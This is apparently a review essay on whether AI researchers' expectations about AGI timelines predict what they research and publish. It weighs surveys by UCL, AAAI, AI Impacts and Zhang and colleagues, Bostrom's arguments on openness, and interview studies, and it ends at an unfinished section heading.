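# Do AI researchers' expectations about AGI predict what they work on and what they publish?

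## What it would take to show that expectations predict conduct

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can. People who work on AI disagree about whether it will arrive, how soon, by what method, and whether the result will be good. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, whose title places an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI itself) in 2027. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a much later date from a 2019 survey of 289 machine-learning authors, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2060 that machines would outdo people at nearly all paid work.

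Disagreements of that size probably affect how researchers spend their careers. Someone who expects AGI in two years has more reason to drop slow projects, change employers or think twice before publishing than someone who expects it in 40 years. To test whether people act on those reasons, a study has to measure both what they expect and what they do, and rule out that something else, such as their employer, causes both.

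### Whose expectation, and of what

A person's expectations about AGI are their beliefs about whether it will come, when, by what method and with what consequences. Their timeline is the date or range of years when they expect it to come, and a short timeline means they expect it soon.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't share an agreed definition of it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and on its scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, already places frontier language models at a first level, "Emerging AGI". Surveys often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead, but that term has had two meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)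 gives an older one, systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, ask about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher bar.

Two people who answer 2030 and 2045 may therefore agree about the technology and differ only over what counts as AGI. Such differences could bias comparisons between employers, not just add noise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* holds that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate definitions that suit their own roadmaps, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also traces many definitions to the companies. If lab staff answer with their employer's definition in mind and academics use a stricter one, the lab staff will report shorter timelines even where both groups expect the same technical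 progress.

The form of the question also affects people's answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, people asked for the years by which human-level machines would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for probabilities at fixed dates. This kind of error makes a real link between belief and conduct look weaker than it is.

An expectation is also different from a preference, since a person who wants AGI late may well expect it early. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared 111 AI professionals' preferences about when to build AGI. AI safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", and people in industry varied more. Those answers don't measure when the respondents expect AGI, or what they work on or publish.

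Conduct here includes research choice and publication practice. Research choice is the topic, method, employer or project that a researcher takes up or leaves. Publication practice is what a researcher or organisation makes public about its research, when, and in how much detail. Withholding covers not publishing a result, delaying it, or removing detail from it. This is different from withholding a model. A frontier lab, one of the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models, can release a chatbot publicly and publish almost nothing about how it made it. Another developer can offer open weights, trained parameters that anyone may download, without releasing its training data.

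The belief and the conduct also have to belong to the same party. Researchers usually have some say over their topic and employer, but where a company runs a pre-publication review (a check of a paper's possible harms or commercial sensitivity), managers decide whether the paper goes out. The researcher's timeline might then predict the topic, but only the managers' timeline could predict whether the paper is published. Public statements are even less direct evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, argues that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. The paper is good evidence of what these two prominent people are ready to assert, but it is poor evidence about the thousands of other researchers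 at frontier companies, and it binds neither company.

### Why a short timeline could push either way

It is not obvious what a researcher who sincerely expects AGI within a few years should do differently about publishing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through the considerations in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), at a time when researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

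Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it intensifies the race between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them get close to the frontier at the same time. Bostrom supposes that making a finished system controllable takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a lead of a few weeks would lose it. With enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards. The same competition rules out any safety measure that makes the system slower or weaker. Openness may also bring AGI sooner, and safety research benefits less from added openness than other AI research does, because it is likely to be fairly open anyway.

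In his account, secrecy also has dangers. A team can fool itself more easily about its system's safety than about its capability, because there are more chances to get objective feedback on capability, so outside critics may help most with safety. Wide access makes it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI. Rivals who expect to share in those benefits also have less reason to put speed before safety.

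Bostrom distinguishes many dimensions of openness, each a matter of degree, and judges them differently. He favours openness about safety techniques and an organisation's goals, finds openness about capabilities mixed, and worries most about sharing algorithms and source code in the last stages of a race. Timelines matter because, if AGI is far off, today's results will have spread by the time they could tighten a race, even if they are withheld now. A project might therefore start open and close later. A researcher who accepted this reasoning, and whose estimate dropped from 30 years to three, should stop publishing algorithms. Bostrom notes that if a project can revoke its openness, that openness isn't a credible promise to share.

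Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, also expects AGI soon but now holds nearly the opposite view. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that there is a good chance someone will train AGI by the end of the decade. He used to think openness was harmful because it would fuel a race that the least careful developer would win. He now wants companies to publish what their systems can do and why they consider them safe, and to let outside scientists study the models, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, that the Chinese government would find out about a secret project anyway, and that he had underrated the danger of a few people holding so much power. He does not cite a change in when he expects AGI as a reason.

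Other proposals also combine disclosure with restriction. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider both mandatory reporting on the automation of AI research and isolated networks that stop weights and sensitive results from leaking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes structured access, which lets outsiders work with a system through controlled channels, because openness may help attackers more than defenders for some risks, including biological ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, favours much more openness and complains that third-party evaluators such as METR currently have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public.

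If short timelines lead half of the people who hold them to share less and the other half to share more, the average would show no effect, even though the belief affected all of them. A single scale from open to closed would also hide differences, since Kokotajlo would count as open on capabilities and closed on weights. A study that recorded only when people expect AGI would miss their beliefs about rivals and concentrated power, which seem to influence much of their conduct.

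It is just as hard to infer what a researcher will work on from the date they expect AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would promote secrecy and divert time and resources from safety research, which would favour capabilities research, meant to make AI systems able to do more. A short timeline is equally a reason to take up alignment research while there is still time, to try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It could also lead someone to leave technical work for policy, or change nothing because the person sees no better option.

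Interviews suggest that researchers can be alarmed about AI risks and still work at a frontier company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies at the time, so at least two of those seven held this view while working for a company that might automate AI research.

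### Prediction, causation and an invented example

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, points out that many disciplines conflate explanation with prediction and assume that a model which explains well must also predict well. With beliefs and conduct, people are mostly tempted to make the reverse inference, that a belief which predicts conduct well must also cause it. Beliefs predict conduct if knowing what someone expects improves a guess about what that person does, and they cause conduct if changing only the belief would change what the person does. A journalist guessing which researchers will stop publishing needs only prediction, but an advocate who hopes to make researchers more careful by persuading them that AGI is near needs the belief to affect conduct.

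In an invented example, 80 of 100 researchers at frontier labs expect AGI soon, as do 20 of 100 academics. Labs withhold the work of 60% of their researchers and universities withhold the work of 10% of theirs, regardless of when those people expect AGI.

| Invented group | Researchers | Researchers with work withheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, expects AGI soon | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Lab, does not | 20 | 12 | 60% |
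| University, expects AGI soon | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| University, does not | 80 | 8 | 10% |

A survey that didn't ask about employers would find that 50% of researchers who expect AGI soon have work withheld, against 20% of the rest. Belief does help predict withholding. Someone who knew nothing about a researcher would put the chance at 35%, and would do better by saying 50% for believers and 20% for everyone else. The employer is a better predictor, with 60% for lab researchers and 10% for others, and once the employer is known, belief adds nothing. Convincing a lab researcher that AGI is a century away would not change the chance that their work is withheld.

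The example does not explain why so many of the lab researchers are believers. They may have joined the labs because they already held beliefs the labs share, which social scientists call sorting. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs.

The invented numbers mean something different if researchers choose employers based on their expectations. Suppose 40 of the 80 believers at the labs would have stayed at a university had they not expected AGI soon. At the labs, 24 of those 40 have work withheld, compared with 4 if they had stayed, so their belief accounts for 20 cases. Comparing colleagues inside a lab would not reveal this effect. The total amount of withholding would hardly change, however, if the labs would otherwise have hired 40 other people and withheld their work at the same rate. Choosing an employer is also a research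 choice, so a researcher who joined a lab because of a short timeline has acted on an expectation, whether or not their papers are later withheld.

Causation can also run in reverse, with people's jobs shaping their beliefs about AGI, or at least the beliefs they state. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. One former lab researcher credited the optimism inside labs to first-hand experience of rapid progress, which may lead people to sincerely expect more of it. Another participant, from a frontier company, said that academics might lose funding for raising such ideas, and a PhD student spoke of the risk of looking like a crackpot. More sceptical participants thought that labs, which answer to investors, gain by over-promising. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the same charge against company leaders, linking their shifting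 timelines to funding cycles and competitive pressure. A founder who needs to raise money may predict rapid progress without expecting it.

Field and colleagues measured expectations and collected participants' own explanations of them, but did not check what anybody had published. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part, and they recruited partly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. The charge in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* is hard to test because a leader who revises a date in good faith leaves much the same evidence as one who revises it to please investors. Knowing the order of events would help distinguish sorting, in which people hold the belief before they take the job, from reverse causation, in which their answers shift after they arrive. A survey that questions everyone only once, when they are already in the job, cannot make this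 distinction.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides expectations, two things could plausibly drive what researchers work on and publish: competition between companies, and funding. They leave somewhat different traces.

| If this drives conduct | Within one employer | Over time | Where, and for which findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Colleagues with short and long timelines act differently | Conduct changes after beliefs change | Also where nothing is sold; findings that bear on AGI, profitable or not |
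| Competition | Colleagues act alike, whatever they believe | Secrecy grows after rivals enter | Companies with something to sell; profitable findings, dangerous or not |
| Funding | Differences follow who pays for the project | Topics, and perhaps stated beliefs, change after the money moves | Wherever researchers depend on grants or investors; topics that funders pay for |

The competition row needs a qualification because rivalry can also produce openness. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how Meta can treat advanced AI as a tool for its other business goals, and how openness helped Google by drawing customers to its AI servers. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls the choice between open and closed a strategic calculation, shaped by business models and regulation, among other factors. Bostrom adds that researchers like to publish and build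 reputations, so an employer that wants the best of them has to allow it. A company weighs gains like these against what its rivals would learn, so the competition explanation predicts that openness will vary with the business model, with secrecy only where the company benefits more from it.

Expectations and competition are also not fully separate. When Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research, participants in 12 interviews expected companies to hold such models back to protect a competitive advantage, and participants in 6 mentioned security or the spread of dangerous capabilities. These answers are forecasts about releasing models, and they seem to favour competition as the explanation for secrecy. But how large the advantage looks depends on what one expects automated research to lead to, and one former lab researcher feared that the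 first company to get there would win permanently. A leader who believes this has far more to lose from a rival's entry than one who expects an ordinary product cycle, so secrecy that follows a rival's arrival could still be partly due to beliefs about AGI.

Findings are more telling when the explanations predict different decisions about whether to publish them. If a company published a lucrative method for ranking advertisements but withheld an equally lucrative training method that could bring AGI closer, commercial value alone would not explain the difference. Withholding both would look like ordinary business, and so would publishing both if the company earned its money from something else.

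Studies have seldom compared AI researchers' expectations with their conduct. *Forecasting AI Progress* came closer than most, since it includes the answers of 49 people who gave HLMI forecasts in both 2016 and 2019. The group's combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so small a sample the change was not statistically significant. On conduct, the paper says only that such beliefs "could potentially shape" research priorities. Many of the 49 presumably have publication records covering both years, so a first step would be to match those records to their answers.

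Economists have tested whether investors' expectations predict their conduct. In *Five Facts About Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2020) surveyed a large panel of wealthy retail investors about their expectations and matched the answers to administrative records of what they held and traded. Portfolios reflected beliefs, though the effect was small on average and varied with wealth, attention, trading frequency and confidence. A change in belief did not predict when someone would trade, but when they did trade, it affected the direction and size of the trade. Researchers may well behave the same way. Someone whose AGI timeline shortens in March may have to wait for a grant to end or a job to open before acting on it, and a follow-up in June would find no change in their work.

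## Surveys on AGI, research priorities and openness

The large surveys of AI researchers record what people expect or what they think the field should do, but not what the same people later worked on or published, so they can't show that expectations change behavior. They can help show whether researchers who expect AGI want different things from those who don't. If both groups wanted the same amount of secrecy and safety research, it would be harder to believe that their expectations lead them to work on or publish different things.

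### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

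The UCL team asked respondents how far they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", without defining AGI. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. This is a loose measure of expectation, because someone who expects AGI in 2035 and someone who thinks it will take two centuries can both agree. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the question set no timeline, and that people answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

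Across the whole sample, 40% of researchers said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said that it should, according to Tech Brew. Those who thought AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to want fast development, and they also tended to see more benefits than risks. One would expect the opposite if believing in AGI mainly made researchers cautious. But a general enthusiasm for AI could lead researchers both to think AGI inevitable and to want fast development, even if the belief itself had no effect. The published results can't rule this out, because they compare groups of respondents without controlling for overall optimism.

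The UCL team also asked people to write down their biggest worry about AI, and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or some comparable catastrophe) or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. In the first group 2% named hype, compared with 10% in the second.

These ratios are large, but the numbers behind them are small. Existential risk made up 3.4% of all answers and alignment 4.0%, so the 5% probably applies to each topic separately. If the written answers divided between believers and sceptics as the full sample did, about 95 believers and about nine sceptics named existential risk. About 19 in 20 believers were more worried about something else. The result for hype may not add much either, because saying that AGI is not inevitable and complaining about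 hype partly express the same opinion. Believers also named privacy more often (5% against 2%), which has no obvious connection to AGI. They may differ from sceptics in other ways, such as their subfield or country, that explain this gap and some of the others.

So the belief is associated with both wanting faster progress and worrying about catastrophe. It is unclear from the percentages whether the same people hold both views. A small worried minority within a mostly enthusiastic group would produce this pattern, and an average for "believers" would then describe neither part well.

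Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and a majority also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not define "open source", which people in the field use for anything from downloadable weights to the full training code and data. They report no comparison between belief in AGI and either of these answers. The list of findings that accompanies the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, doesn't include one either, although it mentions a "sense of technological inevitability" and differences between optimists and pessimists. The UCL team could presumably make the comparison quickly, since it put these questions to the same people.

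Even that comparison would concern other people's models as much as the respondent's own work. An academic can want Google to open its models while keeping their own code private until their next paper is out. The survey's question about research priorities has a similar limit. It asked how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI, and respondents strongly favoured healthcare and education over military uses. A researcher might hold that view about government funding while working on something else.

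### Doubts that current methods will reach AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about the route to AGI in a survey that received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% had a mainly academic affiliation and 19% were in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to 76% of respondents, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

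The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported the 76% as doubt about language models, but the survey question covered current AI approaches in general. The figure also doesn't show when respondents expect AGI. Some of the 76% might think that scaling will fail but a new idea will succeed within five years, which gives them a good reason to work on new ideas. Others might see no alternative to scaling, and may therefore see no reason to think about AGI at all.

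The priority question has a different weakness in that nearly anyone can agree with the popular answer. An engineer working on AGI at a frontier lab could sincerely say that an acceptable balance of risks and benefits comes first, and believe their own employer is the most likely to achieve that balance.

AAAI did ask something close to a question about research choice, which was how relevant each of the report's themes was to respondents' own research. For ethics and safety, 67.5% said it was relevant or very relevant. That is almost certainly not a share of the whole sample, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning, 31% on robots and other embodied systems, and 36% on *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 71.88% and 49.38%, match what 160 answers would give. If 160 is right, 108 people called ethics and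 safety relevant or very relevant to their research, or 23% of the 475 respondents, and the views of the 315 who didn't answer on that theme are unknown. The AGI results may also cover only part of the sample.

The ethics chapter doesn't break down its answers by what people believed about AGI. That breakdown would have been useful, because whether a topic is relevant to someone's own research is much closer to what they do than whether they think the field should prioritise it.

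Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, answered similar questions before ChatGPT came out. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, surveyed 480 people in May and June 2022. Its main results cover the 327 who had recently published at least twice in the field's leading venues, roughly 5% of everyone who met that standard. Of these 327, 57% agreed that recent research had made significant progress towards AGI, and 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Those who agreed with the first statement were not necessarily the same people who agreed with the second.

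The NLP survey also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. They predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. This error matters because researchers choose topics partly by what they think reviewers and employers believe. Someone who doubted that scaling would work, but thought that half the field disagreed, might have taken up scaling anyway.

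### Which parts of research should be public

The most detailed evidence about openness comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, when OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages because it feared misuse.

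Most respondents (59%) agreed that research institutions, including companies and universities, should practise pre-publication review, with 20% agreeing strongly and 39% somewhat. The survey described this review as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Supporting review is a weaker position than supporting withholding, because a person can want every risky paper discussed and still expect nearly all of them to be published.

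Each respondent also rated three aspects of research, drawn at random from a list of seven, on a six-point scale that ran from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought that researchers should almost always share results and detailed descriptions of methods, and that sharing code, training data and trained models should be encouraged rather than required.

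A researcher in 2019 could therefore withhold a trained model without breaking a norm that most colleagues held, but withholding even an outline of the method would have broken one. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons, which may have included concerns about misuse, private data, commercial value or the work of preparing files for others to use.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted AI safety to be given higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, but the 2016 definition of AI safety was narrower. It covered only research aimed mainly at reducing risks by more than making systems more capable already does. By 2019 the definition included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which covers a lot of ordinary engineering. The change in wording probably explains some of the 21-point rise, as noted in the paper.

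Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who knew more about AI safety were significantly more likely to support pre-publication review, as were those who wanted safety to have more priority. This is about as close as any of these surveys comes to linking researchers' views on advanced AI to a willingness to hold papers back. But respondents could want more safety research without expecting AGI. Zhang and colleagues defined safety so broadly that someone worried about self-driving cars, with no opinion about AGI, could give the same answers as someone who expects AGI in ten years.

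The survey could have tested directly whether AGI expectations predict views on openness. The same questionnaire also asked for forecasts, which were reported separately in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the source of the estimate of a 50% chance by 2060. So for at least some respondents, the research team has both a timeline and an opinion on what researchers should share, and could compare the two without collecting new data. Outsiders can't, because the team promised respondents privacy and has not released their individual answers.

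### Surveys that ask for dates

AI Impacts has asked researchers for dates in four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts says it kept almost all of the 2016 questions and warns that the 2019 survey by Zhang's team had reworded many of them, including the definition of HLMI. Reading the 2019 estimate as part of a trend with the others would therefore be a mistake.

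The 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. The survey asked other respondents when every human occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two milestones sound nearly equivalent, since it is hard to see which occupation would remain out of reach for another 69 years if machines can do every task better and more cheaply. Whether a researcher appears to expect short or very long timelines can evidently depend on which question the survey asks.

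The 13-year drop doesn't show whether researchers' conduct changes after their beliefs do, because each survey round recruits its own sample of recent authors. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations in 2023 from authors at two publication venues to authors at six. The surveys measured a change in the field's answers without identifying which individuals had changed their minds.

AI Impacts also asks about priorities. The 2023 respondents broadly agreed that research on minimising the risks of AI should have more priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The paper's headline results don't show whether these answers vary with respondents' forecasts. It should be possible to check this, but only for some respondents, because AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of them. If half of the 2,778 saw a given timeline question and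 a quarter saw a given question on priorities, about 350 people would have answered both, seven times as many as the 49 who gave forecasts in both 2016 and 2019.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, including people who had attended conferences on AGI and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They used the older, less demanding definition of HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among the AGI-conference attendees and 2050 among the most-cited authors. Attending an AGI conference was fairly unusual for an AI researcher in 2012, so the difference is slight evidence that people who spent their time on AGI expected it sooner.

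The two groups differed more about method than about timing. When asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the attendees chose whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in software, and none of the most-cited authors did. The ten-year gap between the groups' medians is small beside the decades of uncertainty that individual respondents expressed, and a disagreement about method seems at least as likely to determine what someone works on. The comparison doesn't show whether attendees held their beliefs before they came to the conference. Response rates also differed, with replies from 72 of the 111 attendees but only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors.

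### Industry and academia

There is little survey evidence for the common assumption that researchers in industry expect AGI sooner than academics do, mostly because few surveys have published the comparison.

O'Donovan and colleagues report several differences between sectors, but none in belief that AGI is inevitable. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Across the whole sample, people who named hype were more likely to doubt AGI, so company researchers look, if anything, slightly more like sceptics on this measure. Karanam, who coded most of the written answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry named existential risk.

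The AI Impacts results are similar. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes that industry and academic respondents both gave a median chance of at least 5% to human extinction or something similarly bad. She reports a clearer difference by region. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others and rated the risk higher. On openness, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics' and industry researchers' views on what should be shared.

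The 2025 survey that asked 111 AI experts when they would like AGI to be built also grouped them by role, as academics, industry professionals or AI safety researchers. Respondents needed graduate-level coursework or a year of professional experience in machine learning. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. In this survey, views seem to differ more by whether people work on safety than by whether they work for a company. This is nearly circular as evidence about research choice, since people become safety researchers largely because they believe AI is dangerous.

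These surveys provide little evidence about frontier labs. Their "industry" category includes both people who detect fraud for banks and people who train language models for OpenAI, and jobs like the former are far more common. If lab researchers expected AGI ten years earlier than everyone else, the industry average might hardly change. Zhang and colleagues also note that their sample may underweight product-focused researchers, who publish less at conferences.

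The UCL team hypothesizes that, contrary to the usual assumption, the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step away. It borrows this idea, that "distance lends enchantment", from the sociology of technology. The team considers its results to support the hypothesis, but the evidence is thin because the survey mainly compares researchers with the British public, and more than three quarters of the researchers worked outside industry.

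People at frontier labs are closest to the most capable systems, and the former lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that this closeness made them more optimistic. To test this, a survey would have to identify frontier-lab staff separately.

### Low response rates and disputed questions

Most of the people invited to these surveys didn't answer.

| Survey | When | Responses | Share of those invited | What its authors compared |
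|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% | Belief in AGI with views on speed and main worry |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 | No rate in the report's introduction | Answers reported theme by theme |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | Views on safety with support for pre-publication review |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Region of study with timelines and risk estimates |

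The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6% for its survey, and Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are right. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and 4,260 (4.3%) remained after the team removed incomplete surveys and those without recorded consent.

Grace argues that a 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. AI Impacts also paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. It then compared respondents with nonrespondents. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia at about 84%. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison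 and found that their respondents were more often academics, and had less-cited work, than nonrespondents.

Checks like these help to show whether an average is about right. They are less useful for judging a link between two opinions, because a low response rate can create a link where none exists. In an invented population of 4,000 researchers, half expect AGI soon, half favour openness, and the two views are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 1,000 people. One in five researchers who hold either view or both replies to a survey, because the subject interests them, but only one in 20 of those who hold neither does. The survey gets 650 responses, a rate of 16%. Among the 400 respondents who expect AGI soon, 200 favour openness, or 50%. Among the 250 who don't, 200 favour openness, or 80%. A reader would wrongly conclude that expecting AGI soon makes researchers less likely to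 favour openness, though the two views are unrelated in the full population.

Nothing suggests that the real surveys are distorted this badly. But O'Donovan and colleagues found differences of only a few percentage points in people's main worries, and a much milder version of the same effect could produce those.

Critics have also objected to asking researchers for forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the surveys are influenced by effective altruism, a movement whose funders have supported both AI Impacts and campaigns about existential risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so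 there is little incentive to please funders, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. She accepts that the forecasts are rough and shouldn't be treated as reliable. She thinks they are still worth having because policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

In studying the link between expectations and conduct, it matters a great deal whether respondents held their beliefs before taking the survey. The accuracy of their forecasts matters much less, because a researcher who wrongly expects AGI in 2028 may still leave a PhD programme over it.

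To show that people alarmed about AI weren't driving the results, Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence against the charge of bias. But the lowest option on that question was illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this", and respondents who chose it probably made up their estimates on the spot. Those estimates can hardly have influenced their choice of research topic. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal. If expectations affect conduct, the effect should be strongest in this group, and an average over the whole sample could easily miss it.

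### What people say the field should do

The 68% of researchers who want safety to have more priority may not be willing to work on it themselves. Their answer doesn't commit them to anything, and they may hope that somebody else will do the work. Checking whether researchers have acted on this view requires other evidence, such as the share of papers that deal with safety. One respondent to the AAAI survey complained that their students graduate and then do the opposite of what the world needs.

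Zhang and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring behaviour when they asked researchers about military work. Of the researchers who opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such work themselves if their organisation took it up, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Across the whole sample, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Researchers do sometimes act on their views, though signing a petition with many colleagues is much easier than resigning.

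The surveys have no equivalent question about AGI. They did not ask researchers whether they would drop a project or withhold a result if they came to believe that AGI was five years away, or whether they had already done so. Researchers seem willing to describe how they work. In the AAAI survey, 90% of those who answered on evaluation said it took up more than 10% of their working time, and 30% said it took up more than 30%. The survey could also have included a question on whether they had changed topic in the past two years, and why.

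## Interviews with 97 researchers and what they did months later

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and emailed them five to six months later to ask whether they had done anything new at work (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked the researchers when they expected AGI, presented arguments about its risks, and asked roughly half of them whether they would work on alignment. Maheen Shermohammed did the statistical analysis.

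The study recorded the same people's expectations and later conduct. The only conduct it covers is their choice of research, loosely defined, because Gates didn't ask what anyone had published or withheld.

### Timelines and interest in alignment

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the 97 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and chose the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked in academia, and the median age was 30.

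Gates described AGI roughly as AI general enough to replace people in all current jobs, including those of chief executives and scientists. At some point in the interview, 73 of the 97 researchers said it would happen. Of those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). The "within 50 years" category groups people who expected AGI in five years with people who expected it in 45, so the study can't show whether they behave differently.

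Some of the researchers may have formed their timelines during the interview. Gates introduced the question by describing ten years of progress, from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 to GPT-3, and asked whether continued investment would eventually produce general systems. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date. Gates checked four of those nine transcripts, and in all four the person said "never" before giving a date.

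Researchers with shorter timelines were more interested in alignment research. Three people already worked on it, and all three expected AGI within 50 years. Another 13 said they were interested, 35 said they were not, and 46 gave no usable answer. People who expected AGI in more than 200 years answered much like those who thought it would never come.

The comparison with people who ruled AGI out is weak because only five of those 21 people answered the question about interest. Gates tended not to ask people who rejected AGI or the risk arguments, to avoid frustrating them. None of the 21 expressed interest, compared with 16 of the 73 who expected AGI. Of the 50 people with usable answers to both questions, 16 were interested. If interest had nothing to do with belief in AGI, five people drawn at random from those 50 would all have said no about 13% of the time.

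### Twelve people who did something new

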